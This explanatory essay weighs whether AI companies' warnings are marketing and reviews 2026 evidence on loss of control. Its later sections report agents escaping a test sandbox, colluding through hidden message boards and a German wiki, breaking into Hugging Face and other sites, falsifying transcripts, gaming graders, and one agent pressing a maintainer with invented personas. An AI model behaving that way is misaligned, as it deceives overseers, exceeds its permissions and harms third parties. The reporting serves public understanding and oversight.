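These accusations are in tension, because Sacks thinks the warnings lead to strict regulation and Kayser-Bril thinks they help prevent it. Kayser-Bril's main example is Ursula von der Leyen, the President of the European Commission, who in September 2023 repeated the words of the extinction statement, praised American companies' voluntary rules seconds later, and within months was pushing to weaken the EU's AI Act. A company could want strict rules of one kind and lax rules of another, so Sacks and Kayser-Bril could each be right about different laws. But no outcome could refute the theory of someone who treats every new law as proof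 of capture and every missing law as proof of distraction.

Newport also makes a moral argument. If the companies believe that their products might destroy the economy or the species, he wrote, they must stop building them at once and try to stop everyone else. If they don't believe it, they are frightening millions of people to enrich a few shareholders. The usual defence is that less careful rivals would carry on regardless, an excuse he mocks in the Ford example. Newport may be right that sincere executives ought to stop, but their failure to stop is weak evidence of insincerity, because people often keep doing profitable things they believe are harmful. One of his readers pointed out that fossil-fuel companies in the 1970s knew of the grave risks of their business and stayed in it.

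### Whether warnings pay, and whether that is why companies issue them

Some of Anthropic's critics think its warnings are bad for business. On Sacks's podcast in August 2026, the investor Gavin Baker blamed Dario Amodei for the public's negative view of AI. That view has fed opposition to data centres, and Baker fears it is making business difficult for AI companies. Amodei replied, in a post that Willison (2026) reproduced, that people had distrusted companies, governments and the technology industry for decades and that AI was "just the latest iteration". Both men have a financial interest in how the public sees AI. Baker's claim that the warnings hurt the industry is compatible with Sacks's claim that they are a clever way to profit only if Anthropic gains at the industry's expense.

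If warnings of danger helped sell AI, one would expect more sellers to use them. In a 2024 issue of The Obsolete Newsletter, when nine of the world's ten most valuable companies were technology firms, the journalist Garrison Lovely found that Elon Musk was the only current head of a big technology firm to state outright that AI threatened human existence. Satya Nadella of Microsoft was "not at all worried", and Jensen Huang of Nvidia compared AI to a microwave oven. Mark Zuckerberg reportedly invited Musk to a meeting in 2014 to persuade him to tone down his warnings, because Zuckerberg did not want lawmakers to think that companies like Facebook would do harm. However, a young company looking for its first investors might need a mystique that a large company with existing customers may not.

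The history Kayser-Bril cites also weakens his argument. He notes that even the nuclear industry always played down the risk of catastrophe and never tried to profit from it, and he concludes that AI companies have invented a radically new strategy. A simpler explanation is that no earlier industry advertised its products as potentially lethal because doing so is usually bad for sales. If so, at least some AI executives probably mean what they say.

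Statements AI leaders made before they had anything to sell are better evidence of what they believed. Sam Altman wrote in February 2015, nearly a year before OpenAI's founding, that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. His public statements became more cheerful as OpenAI grew. In 2023 he told Congress about risks to privacy, children and jobs but did not mention that threat, according to *Isn’t this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. His essay of September 2024 did not mention extinction. Amodei published 14,000 words on AI's benefits the following month. Lovely attributes the change to pressure from investors and lawyers and, above all, to the prospect of regulation. If he is right, commercial pressure pushed the companies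 towards reassurance.

A commenter on Lovely's article read the same record differently, suggesting that Altman may have used fear to raise money for OpenAI and stopped once it got in the way. Lovely largely agreed that this could have happened, though he guessed that Altman had believed what he said in 2015. A pattern from 2024 also can't rule out a commercial motive for the companies' warnings now. By September 2026, with Anthropic weeks from its stock-market listing, Altman and Amodei were both calling for a slowdown. The record makes it hard to believe that the executives invented the danger for profit, but profit may still influence when they mention it and how loudly.

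### What the companies have lobbied for

If AI companies warn of danger to win rules that hurt their rivals, as Sacks charges, they should be asking lawmakers for such rules. Most have opposed them instead. OpenAI, Google and Meta all fought SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that Lovely describes as the first real attempt at binding AI safety rules in the United States, and the governor vetoed it. By then, the leaders of OpenAI and Google DeepMind had said publicly that AI could lead to human extinction. Companies that warn in general terms but resist a specific law fit Kayser-Bril's suspicion much better than Sacks's.

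Anthropic, by contrast, was the only major developer to back SB 53, a 2025 California law that requires more transparency from leading developers, according to *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* (Nolan, 2025). It also repeatedly opposed a federal proposal to bar states from regulating AI for ten years, although the federal bill it was circulating by October 2026 would have overridden some state laws. It pressed for tighter controls on exports of advanced chips to China as well. Those controls would hamper Chinese competitors, whatever their other effects.

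Amodei's first answer to Sacks, in October 2025, was mostly diplomatic. He complained of inaccurate claims about Anthropic's policies and agreed with Vice President JD Vance that the country should maximise helpful uses of AI and minimise harmful ones. In August 2026 he addressed the charge itself, writing on X that whether regulation leads to capture depends on what the regulation contains, and that Anthropic tries "very hard" to propose rules that slow frontier developers and favour smaller ones. Many of the rules it has supported exempt companies below a certain revenue or training budget, or apply only to the most capable models. Sacks replied that any regulator would be a "DMV for AI", referring to the American offices that issue driving licences. He predicted that models would wait in long queues for approval and that the US would be handicapped against China.

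The exemptions are a good argument against the claim that Anthropic wants to crush start-ups, since a company below the threshold has little or nothing to comply with. They offer less relief to a rival that is just reaching the frontier, or to a developer of open-weight models whose latest release is among the most capable. Kahn, who sided with Amodei, granted that large firms usually find compliance easier, but he doubted that this decides how concentrated an industry becomes. San Francisco, for example, has more than 3,000 restaurants even though it regulates them heavily.

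Anthropic looks most like the company Sacks describes in its position on open-weight models. In July 2026, Google and OpenAI joined dozens of others in signing a letter in support of open models, but Anthropic did not. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) described the company as "alone in defending the business model all three companies still depend on". Amodei said that Anthropic had never called for a ban and described less capable open models as a public good, but he repeated his case for tighter controls on chips and on dangerous model behaviour. All three companies sell access to closed models and stand to gain if governments restrict open ones, so this shared motive does not explain why only Anthropic declined to sign. It may be pursuing the advantage more boldly than the others, or it may be more worried about models that cannot be withdrawn after release.

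### Where the concern comes from

The companies did not start the fear that AI could escape human control. In their online supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares write that researchers with no commercial incentive, themselves included, were warning against a race to smarter-than-human AI years before these companies existed. They told Altman and Musk that founding OpenAI seemed foolish and likely to increase the danger, and before Amodei joined OpenAI, they advised him against making AI systems ever larger.

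Many people who warn about the dangers of AI today have no financial stake in an AI developer. Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited living scientists, stayed out of the big technology companies. Others have given up equity or risked losing it. Daniel Kokotajlo was prepared to lose his equity in OpenAI when he left, and Jacob Coxon left Anthropic before his equity had vested.

Ng points out that raising alarm brings rewards besides money. People who make mild statements about danger get attention and praise, which encourages them to go further, and then they feel bound to stay consistent with what they have said. Some hope to sell services to companies that must comply with new rules. Outsiders may also have learned their arguments from the same small circle as the insiders, in which case their agreement is weaker evidence than the same number of independent opinions would be. Still, the rewards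 Ng lists are a reason to check what the outsiders say rather than dismiss it. Ng himself concedes that any particular person's motives are hard to guess, and says he therefore usually argues about the effects of policies.

The companies did more to spread the concern than to originate it. Kayser-Bril notes that American government papers from 2016 and European Commission papers from 2021 did not list the collapse of society among the risks of AI. By September 2023, von der Leyen was warning of extinction, quoting a statement that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had signed. Their signatures probably helped bring into politics a worry that a small group of researchers had long held. It is impossible to tell from this how much they helped, because hundreds of researchers also signed, including Geoffrey Hinton, whose work underlies modern AI. The premise that concern comes from the companies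 is true of people who first heard of the danger from an executive and never looked further, but not of those who became concerned through the research.

### The restricted release of Mythos

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced a model that it would not sell to the public, and critics have since used this as their main example of fear as marketing. In *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company wrote that Claude Mythos Preview could surpass all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting software flaws. It said the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw, in the operating system OpenBSD, had gone unnoticed for 27 years and let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Another had been in the video software FFmpeg for 16 years, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times.

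Anthropic gave access to launch partners such as Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, so they could fix their systems before similar models spread. It promised up to $100 million in free usage. After that, participants would pay $25 per million tokens (word fragments) the model reads and $125 per million it writes.

Sam Altman called Anthropic's warnings about Claude Mythos "clearly incredible marketing". He compared the company to someone who announces that he has built a bomb and offers to sell you a shelter for $100 million, according to Shopifreaks' *Sam Altman accused Anthropic of fear-based marketing with Claude Mythos* (2026). Altman runs Anthropic's closest competitor, so listeners should discount his claims for self-interest too. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who had no such interest, wrote "I feel that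 we were played" in *Three reasons to think that the Claude Mythos announcement from Anthropic was overblown*. Planet Earth and Beyond's *Claude Mythos Probably Isn't What You Think It Is* reported that Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, dismissed the claims as "BS from self-delusion". The article also described the timing as suspicious, because the announcement followed weeks of bad press about Anthropic's coding assistant.

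The more useful criticisms concerned the evidence:

- Human experts had checked only 198 of the model's reports. They agreed with its assessment in about 90% of those cases, and Anthropic extrapolated from them to "thousands", according to Soha's *Quái vật AI của Anthropic*.
- Anthropic reported that Mythos had turned flaws in part of the Firefox browser into working attacks in 72.4% of attempts. Without the two easiest flaws the figure fell to about 4%, as Anthropic's own system card acknowledged, according to Ta Nea's *Anthropic* (2026).
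- The security company AISLE reproduced one of the headline findings with eight open-weight models, one of them tiny and very cheap. Marcus, who made a similar point, added that such models had been working on a simplified version of the task and that Mythos was more sophisticated.

The AI Security Institute, a British government body, then tested Mythos on tasks that required breaking into a system to retrieve a hidden piece of text. Mythos succeeded in 73% of the expert-level tasks, none of which any model could complete before April 2025. The institute also built a simulated attack on a company network that takes 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Its *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* records that Mythos was the first model to finish the attack, in 3 of 10 attempts. Mythos averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Anthropic's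 Claude Opus 4.6. But the simulated network had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so the institute could not say whether Mythos would get into a well-defended system. Mythos also failed a second simulation. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that in May a newer version finished the first simulation in 6 of 10 attempts and the second in 3 of 10.

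People who maintain software got mixed results. Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox that an early version of Mythos had found, compared with 22 from an earlier collaboration using Opus 4.6. In *The zero-days are numbered*, Mozilla's engineers judged the model "every bit as capable" as the best human researchers, though it had found nothing that an elite human could not have found. Mozilla was collaborating with Anthropic, but it had to repair the flaws itself. The security expert Schneier (2026) called the number of vulnerabilities extraordinary in *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox*.

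Daniel Stenberg, who leads the development of curl, a data-transfer program installed on billions of devices, was much less impressed. In *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026), he reports that someone with access ran Mythos on curl's 178,000 lines of code and sent him a report of five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. After some hours, his team had reduced them to one, of low severity. He concluded that the hype had been "primarily marketing". He also cautioned that this was a single program, and that other AI tools had already prompted two to three hundred fixes to it in the previous eight to ten months, leaving fewer easy flaws to find.

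Stenberg also wrote that all modern AI models are good at finding security flaws and that anyone with some time can now use them to do so. AISLE's result supports this. If small, cheap models can do part of what Mythos does, then Anthropic exaggerated how special its product was, but attackers have more tools than Anthropic suggested. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that, in the British institute's measurements, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 also ran well ahead of the rate of progress the institute had estimated in February. On this evidence, the announcement was good marketing and overstated Mythos's lead, but its central warning was largely correct.

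Critics often compare Mythos to GPT-2, a text generator. In 2019 OpenAI at first withheld the full version of GPT-2 for fear that people would misuse it, then released it in stages over the year. Slate ran a headline calling the program "too dangerous to release" (The Lowdown Blog, 2026). GPT-2 looks harmless today. Several of the people who scaled it up or released it went on to found, lead or advise Anthropic, as *Anthropic's leading researchers acted as moderate* documents. That false alarm should therefore lower confidence in their predictions about what a model might do in the world. It has less bearing on Mythos's abilities, which a government institute has measured.

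Anthropic's later decision to sell such a model supports both readings of its motives. On 9 June, two months after calling such models too dangerous to release and just over a week after filing confidentially for its stock-market listing, Anthropic put a version called Fable 5 on general sale at twice the price of its previous best model. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*, reports the company's explanation that its safeguards had improved, with a weaker model answering most requests in high-risk areas such as biology and cybersecurity. Anthropic had said in April that it wanted to sell such models widely once it had safeguards, so the release broke no promise. A cynic would still note that the earlier restriction had been effective publicity for the release.

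One of the new safeguards suited Anthropic commercially. Fable 5 gave deliberately worse help with some AI research without telling the user. After an outcry from developers, Anthropic agreed to notify users but kept a limit on requests about building highly capable AI, according to *Behold Mythos!*. The limit may reduce the risk of recursive self-improvement, but it also hinders anyone who wants to use Anthropic's model to build a competing one.

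But the warning also hurt Anthropic. The White House opposed its plan to extend access to Mythos from about 50 companies to 120, partly on security grounds. It also began to discuss government review of new models before release, an idea that Trump officials had mocked. Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to give the government early access to their models. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*, whose author discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, took this as proof that the concerns had been real all along. Someone who shares Sacks's suspicions could reply that fear had brought regulation to the whole industry, as he predicted. In the short run, though, the government stopped Anthropic from adding customers.

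Anthropic's warning about Mythos was mainly about misuse by criminals and hostile states, so it bears only indirectly on loss of control. A system that can work its way through a network unaided has one of the abilities it would need to escape control. But the British testers had instructed Mythos to attack and given it access, so their results do not show whether it would attack without being told to.

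### How much of the concern would go

If all three premises are true, the companies' warnings provide no evidence about the danger, and a listener should rely on the remaining evidence. Anyone who fears AI mainly because Amodei thinks a swarm of agents could take over the internet within a year, or because Evan Hubinger puts the chance of extinction above 10%, would have to give up most of that fear until they found another reason for it. Claims about unreleased models that only the developer has seen would also provide no evidence.

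None of this would show that AI is safe. The arguments that Yudkowsky and Soares made before OpenAI existed would be no stronger or weaker. Bengio's judgement and the British institute's test results would not be affected either, since neither depends on whether executives are sincere.

Each of the three suspected motives also gives people reason to question something different. If the warnings are advertising, people should doubt what companies say about the power of their products. If they are lobbying, people should closely examine the rules the companies propose, but companies can use a real danger to justify self-serving rules. If they are a distraction, the complaint is about priorities. Surveys and experiments can test whether talk of catastrophe reduces concern for present harms, but even if it does, the catastrophe could still be possible. Dan Hendrycks, whose Center for AI Safety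 organised the extinction statement, told critics in 2023 that it would be reckless to attend only to present harms and equally reckless to ignore them.

Marcus felt "played" by the Mythos announcement, but he did not ask people to stop worrying. In *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, he endorsed a friend's view that outsiders cannot tell real concern from fear-mongering used as marketing. He thought governments should therefore oversee what companies release, so that the public would not depend on the word of chief executives.

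## Evidence of loss of control that does not rest on the companies' word

By the autumn of 2026, outsiders had plenty of evidence about AI agents that did not depend on executives' motives, which outsiders cannot see. An agent is a model that works through a long task by itself, using software tools. For someone who distrusts the companies, the value of each piece of evidence depends on who would have had to lie or make a mistake for it to be false.

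A developer can describe its own incident largely as it likes. It has less control over the account of investigators who spend days in its records, though it still chooses which records they see. Victims, journalists and government testers have their own interests, but they do not sell the model. Anyone can repeat an experiment on a model that is on sale, and readers can check the steps of a theoretical argument without relying on anyone's testimony.

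### The break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face, the victim of the July break-in, gave the first public account of it in *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July. The company said an autonomous system of AI agents had got into part of its production infrastructure and moved through it over a weekend. The attack log contained more than 17,000 events. The agents had reached some internal datasets and several credentials, but the company found no sign that they had tampered with the models it hosts for the public. It reported the intrusion to law enforcement without knowing whose agents they were.

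OpenAI came forward five days later, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI (2026) said that several of its models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one, had been taking a test of hacking ability with some safeguards switched off. It said they had escaped from an environment without direct internet access and broken into Hugging Face to get the test's solutions. OpenAI described the models as "hyperfocused" on passing. It did not mention how many agents had taken part, or that they had worked together.

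Some commentators wondered whether this announcement and a similar one from Anthropic were stunts to show off powerful products, according to Out-Law's *UK security body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents*. That is hard to believe in Hugging Face's case, because OpenAI would have needed Hugging Face's help or would have had to stage a real break-in and risk a criminal investigation. Hugging Face did have something to gain from the story, since an attack by a swarm of machines is less embarrassing than an ordinary security lapse, and its chief executive used the occasion to argue for open AI. But it published its first account before anyone had named OpenAI. Its later 23-page report is less independent, because OpenAI contributed to it, as Fortune (2026) noted.

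The fullest account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), by two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group. It describes what they learned in six days at OpenAI. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another found a way to leave each other messages, and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents joined the attack.

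OpenAI had unintentionally given many of these agents tasks with no legitimate solution. The agents soon worked out how to produce the right answers anyway, but expected a grading program to read their records and disqualify them. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the grading worked, although OpenAI had first reported that they did it to steal answers. As far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI's grading included no such check, so the agents could have scored full marks by handing in what they had. Their written reasoning showed that they recognised the attack as out of bounds and unethical, but they joined because it would help the other agents.

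OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so most never joined the message board. But of the 533 active on it as the attack sped up, more than 90% quickly took part.

The investigators could not run the unreleased model, which accounted for about 95% of the agents involved. They could not search OpenAI's systems themselves and had to ask for data. Their agreement with OpenAI excluded earlier episodes in training, which went back to May, and an intrusion into OpenAI's own infrastructure that continued after 13 July. OpenAI could also redact anything that was not already public, although the investigators reported no important redactions beyond those they marked. They took no payment for the assessment, but OpenAI gave them free use of GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words long. They therefore depended on one of the models under investigation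 to do most of the reading and could not rule out that it had misled them. The agents had also falsified small parts of the record in about 7% of the transcripts.

OpenAI could have hidden something from this investigation more easily than it could have invented what the investigators found. They picked 100 messages at random and searched the transcripts for the action that had produced each one. From the matches, they estimated that their transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95% of the relevant messages. To fake that result, OpenAI would have had to forge two enormous records that agreed with each other, and the forgery would have made it look worse than its own July announcement did. The findings about those few days in July are therefore unlikely to be hype, but what happened outside those days is much less certain.

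### Agents on a German wiki

In late August two researchers, Sydney Von Arx of the nonprofit Nightingale and Cormac Slade Byrd, were searching the web for traces of unauthorised AI agents when they found more than 15,000 edits by agents on DseWiki, a little-used German site for programmers that anyone can edit. Seetharaman and Satter first reported the story for Reuters on 4 September, in *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*. According to their report, the agents had been using the site since May to share ways to cheat on tasks, get around OpenAI's restrictions and hide what they did. When a moderator began deleting the pages in June, the agents made backup pages and told each other where to find them.

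The researchers linked the agents to OpenAI through circumstantial evidence. About half the accounts had names such as "OpenAIResearcher", which a prankster could have chosen, but server logs also pointed to a Microsoft cloud service that OpenAI sometimes uses. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* that the activity stopped abruptly after visitors connected with OpenAI came to the site. OpenAI confirmed the incident only after Reuters had reported it. Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that company officials had known about it for weeks. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had discouraged an investigation, and said the case resembled others it had already disclosed.

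Anyone with a web browser could see much of this evidence. Within five days, six sets of investigators had found the same swarm's traces on more than ten other sites, mostly by matching text from the wiki with text elsewhere. Satter and Seetharaman, in *OpenAI’s rogue agents used at least 10 more sites for unauthorized comms*, could not verify every claim, and the totals differed, with one researcher counting 18 sites and Von Arx's group 23. The affected sites included a chemistry wiki that a Massachusetts teacher had set up in 2008. Volunteers were still finding more sites the next day, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026).

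Reuters judged the behaviour on these further sites closer to spam than to hacking. It still matters because the agents were answering obscure research questions, such as how common cancer is in Iowa, and do not seem to have been taking a hacking test. The researchers think that OpenAI had allowed the agents to read the web but not to post on it, and that the agents exploited quirks of old websites to post anyway. Lukasz Olejnik of King's College London told Reuters that rogue behaviour might therefore not be confined to tests of offensive skills.

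### A government test

In July, the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) had an incident of its own during a test of seven models over 122 runs. It had given agents a simulated network to break into and real internet access to fetch tools. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) lists 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. The other five models took none.

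In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. Nobody had instructed it to deceive anyone, but it invented several people and used them to press the project's maintainer to approve the change. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

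Anthropic and OpenAI made the models, but a government institute switched off their filters against hacking, ran the test, kept the records and published the result. The institute has a reason to find dangers in AI because that is its purpose, but in this report it also admitted that its own staff had let an agent reach the public and noticed only when general security monitoring flagged unusual traffic. GitHub, where the agent posted its code, confirmed that some of the agent's actions had broken the site's terms of service.

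### Exaggeration or concealment

The evidence for Anthropic's incidents is mostly the company's own account. OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its records, and on 30 July it published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), which reports that Claude models broke into the systems of three organisations during hacking exercises. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the public repository from which most Python software is installed. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's database.

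In July Anthropic called these cases closer to operational failures, because the models had written that they believed they were in a simulation. In September it withdrew that explanation. When its researchers re-ran the Mythos 5 episode with clearer signs that the systems were real, the model's behaviour hardly changed, and only unambiguous proof made it stop. Anthropic now attributed the behaviour to misalignment, saying the models had discounted evidence that would have kept them from finishing the task and had been reckless about harm. It also added a fourth incident, from January, which its first search had missed. It found no attempt to coordinate with other agents or hide evidence. Anthropic published the full Mythos 5 transcript, so readers can check part of this account. It has also agreed to let METR investigate all four cases.

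Meta also disclosed an incident. *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework* (Freedman and Hadfield, 2026) mentions it with the others and argues that the public knew of these failures only because the companies chose to disclose them. That is true of Anthropic's cases, which nobody detected when they happened, but less true of OpenAI's, because Hugging Face had caught the intruders itself. Four weeks after that article, the wiki report showed that volunteers could also uncover an incident if the agents had left their messages on public pages, though volunteers could not find misbehavior that stayed entirely inside a company's own computers.

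Closer inspection has so far mostly shown that more happened than developers first announced. If they were inventing or inflating incidents to make their products look powerful, it should have shown that less had happened. OpenAI's July post left out the agents' cooperation, which OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledged five weeks later. The company has also conceded that it could have prevented the intrusion by acting on earlier signals, and an executive confirmed a breach at a second company, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki for two months, researchers say*. Anthropic's count of incidents rose from three to four, and what was first described as operational failures was later described as misalignment. Even Ajeya Cotra, who assesses such risks professionally, wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that what she found at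 OpenAI had surprised her.

Haste explains some of this, since early accounts of any accident are incomplete, and Anthropic said its first explanation was mistaken because it wanted to disclose quickly. But haste alone should sometimes make an incident look worse than it was, and it cannot explain weeks of silence about the wiki. Two companies and a handful of cases are too few to establish a general rule, but they are consistent with Anthropic's overstatement in April of Mythos's lead over other models. A company that wants to sell its models has reason to exaggerate their abilities and play down their unauthorized actions.

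Outside investigators can exaggerate as well. Wijk and colleagues worried that the AI system they used to read the transcripts had made the agents look more impressive and better coordinated than they were. They also worried that it had understated the agents' deceptions, because it tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about and judge that agent charitably.

### Whether staged tests exaggerate

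The law firm Lowenstein pointed out that none of the incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI had occurred in ordinary commercial use. The testers had switched off safeguards and asked the models to hack something. Several tasks were also impossible to complete as set, which pushes an agent towards forbidden solutions. On this view, the tests show how models behave in conditions customers never encounter. AISI itself urged caution because it could not tell to what extent its agents had mistaken the real internet for part of a fictional exercise.

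One of Anthropic's experiments supports the critics. When the company rebuilt the Mythos 5 episode as a simulation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of attempts, and the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in about 30%. But the newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated. The 30% rate may therefore be weak evidence of what they would do to a real company. Their statements are not entirely reassuring, though, because Mythos 5 had also written that it was in a simulation while it attacked real systems.

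The impossible tasks explain only part of what AISI saw. In some runs the agent overstepped even though it had the instructions it needed to solve the challenge properly. The behaviour is also not limited to one badly designed test. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, another study from July 2026, reported cheating in every one of the institute's capability evaluations, where cheating means exploiting a flaw in the task or its surroundings instead of doing the task. Cheating can also make a model appear more capable than it is, so the same result can justify more worry about a model's conduct and less about its skill.

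Researchers outside the companies have also studied agents in conditions closer to everyday use. *Agents of Chaos* documents eleven cases in which agents that could use tools and communicate with several parties gave away sensitive information, ran destructive commands, or failed in other ways. In several cases, they reported finishing a task when the state of the computer showed they had not. Because the cases were selected, they show that such failures can happen but not how often. Some are also poor evidence about loss of control, because an agent that obeys a stranger instead of its owner has a security flaw but is still under a person's direction.

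### How close the incidents came to loss of control

Even if we set aside every unsupported company statement, there is strong evidence that AI agents sometimes break the limits people set for them, continue doing so for days, and work together to do it. This would count as loss of control only if people also couldn't readily regain control.

People regained control in these incidents. Most of the agents attacking Hugging Face stopped at once early on 12 July, probably because some outside process had shut them down, and Hugging Face locked out the rest the next day. Some of those remaining agents noted that their access no longer worked and decided to wait. AISI ended all its runs within an hour of the alert. The delays came mainly from people not noticing what was happening. The wiki agents carried on for about two months, and Anthropic took until August to find a break-in from January.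 Containment was also not always complete. After 13 July, a later group of OpenAI agents rediscovered the message board and took up the first group's methods.

The agents' aims also looked narrow. Neither METR's investigators nor Anthropic's reported goals unrelated to the assigned tasks. As far as their reasoning showed, the agents that tampered with their transcripts at OpenAI were trying to fool an automated grader, not people. Some gave up their own chance of passing, or ended their own runs, to gather information for the others. Systems determined to survive would not have done that. But a group whose members will sacrifice themselves for a shared purpose could be harder to contain than a single agent, if that purpose were more harmful than cheating on a test.

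Theory helps explain why agents behave like this, and readers can follow it without trusting a company. Asma Shora of the University of Cambridge set out the usual account in the Hindustan Times. Developers reward models for finishing tasks, so some models learn to collect the reward in ways nobody intended. If a forbidden shortcut earns the same reward as honest work, training strengthens both. This account predicts cheating, particularly on tasks with no honest solution, and the tests found it. It predicts a lasting loss of control only if the tendency persists in systems with much greater capabilities and access.

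Outside reviewers have found the near-term risk small but have not always accepted the companies' reasoning. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its claim that the catastrophic risk from AI systems automating research was very low. In another review in March, METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned actions by Claude Opus 4.6 was "very low but not negligible", but added that it would have been less confident if the model had not been in public use for weeks without a major incident. Neither METR nor, apparently, Anthropic knew that an early version of the same model had broken into other organisations' systems in January. That happened in a test, not in public use, so it does not contradict METR's reasoning, but it shows that an absence of known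 incidents can be weak evidence of safety when nobody has searched the records.

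## The argument that unreliable developers make loss of control more likely

The developers of the runaway agents of 2026 were often slow to notice what was happening. Some people conclude that distrust of developers is a reason to fear loss of control more. They argue from three premises: keeping advanced AI under control requires developers to do costly work, competition rewards them for skipping it, and they have weakened their promises before. If all three are true, someone who expects developers to fall short should think loss of control more likely than someone who trusts them.

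### How much a developer's reliability matters

Suppose an AI system will escape control unless safeguards stop it. The safeguards fail 5% of the time, and the developer actually has them in place with probability r. If r is 0.9, the safeguards have a 10% chance of being missing and a 4.5% chance of being present but failing, so the overall chance of losing control is 14.5%. If r is 0.6, those figures are 40% and 3%, and the total is 43%, about three times as high.

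The general formula is:

*chance of losing control = h × (1 − r + r × f)*

Here h is the chance that the system would escape if nothing stopped it, and f is the chance that safeguards fail when they are in place. The figures below are made up.

| Chance of escape if nothing stops it (h) | Chance that safeguards fail (f) | Loss of control if r = 0.9 | Loss of control if r = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
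| 100% | 5% | 14.5% | 43% |
| 10% | 5% | 1.45% | 4.3% |
| 0% | 5% | 0% | 0% |
| 100% | 50% | 55% | 70% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

If the system poses no hazard, as in the third row, r makes no difference. Distrust can therefore multiply a concern that someone already has for other reasons, such as the tests and incidents of 2026, but it cannot create one. Someone who thinks the hazard is small, as in the second row, should still triple their estimate after losing trust in the developer, but the new estimate will also be small.

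Reliability also matters less when the safeguards are poor. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares write in *Won’t the most reckless companies naturally be the most incompetent* that they do not think any team using modern methods could build a superintelligence without causing a catastrophe. On that view the last row applies, and even a perfectly dependable developer would not help. The argument matters most to people who, like Dario Amodei, think that AI could escape control but that careful developers can prevent it.

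### What caution costs

Developers themselves say that safety work involves trade-offs. Anthropic wrote in its safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), that such work sometimes demands sacrifices and can be "at cross-purposes with immediate competitive and commercial priorities". Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that anything regarding safety and alignment involves a trade-off, according to *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026).

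One such trade-off concerns the scratchpad where many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. Developers can read it to catch misbehaviour, and OpenAI's researchers used it to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. In the summer of 2026, staff at some AI companies discussed designs that would let models reason for longer while writing down less, according to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a syndicated Wall Street Journal report. Developers would see less of what such models were doing, but the models might be more capable, so a developer that refused to adopt them might fall behind.

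Other safety work is affordable or even profitable. Anthropic (2026) reported that its current safeguards against biological and chemical weapons had a reasonable cost, and customers also want agents that follow instructions. But the company expected stricter safeguards to be much harder to achieve. It cited a report in which the research organisation RAND found that security good enough to stop the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible". The premise about cost is therefore better supported for future systems than for present ones.

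Yudkowsky and Soares support the premise about competition with two examples from other industries. Volkswagen cheated on emissions tests from 2008 to 2015, and Boeing's management played down flaws in the flight control system of the 737 MAX, whose crashes killed 346 people. Both companies are still very large, but they were before, too, and they paid large settlements afterwards. The examples therefore show that a big company can survive cutting corners, but not that it gains by doing so.

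The three companies that outside reviewers grade highest on safety, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, also build the most capable models. Caution has evidently not ruined them, though they may just have more money to spend on it. The argument requires only the narrower claim that a developer stands to lose when a safeguard would delay a release and its rivals will not wait. Anthropic made this point in February 2026.

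### Anthropic's promise to pause

In the first version of its framework, from September 2023, Anthropic wrote that its system of safety levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safeguards fell behind. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the passage.

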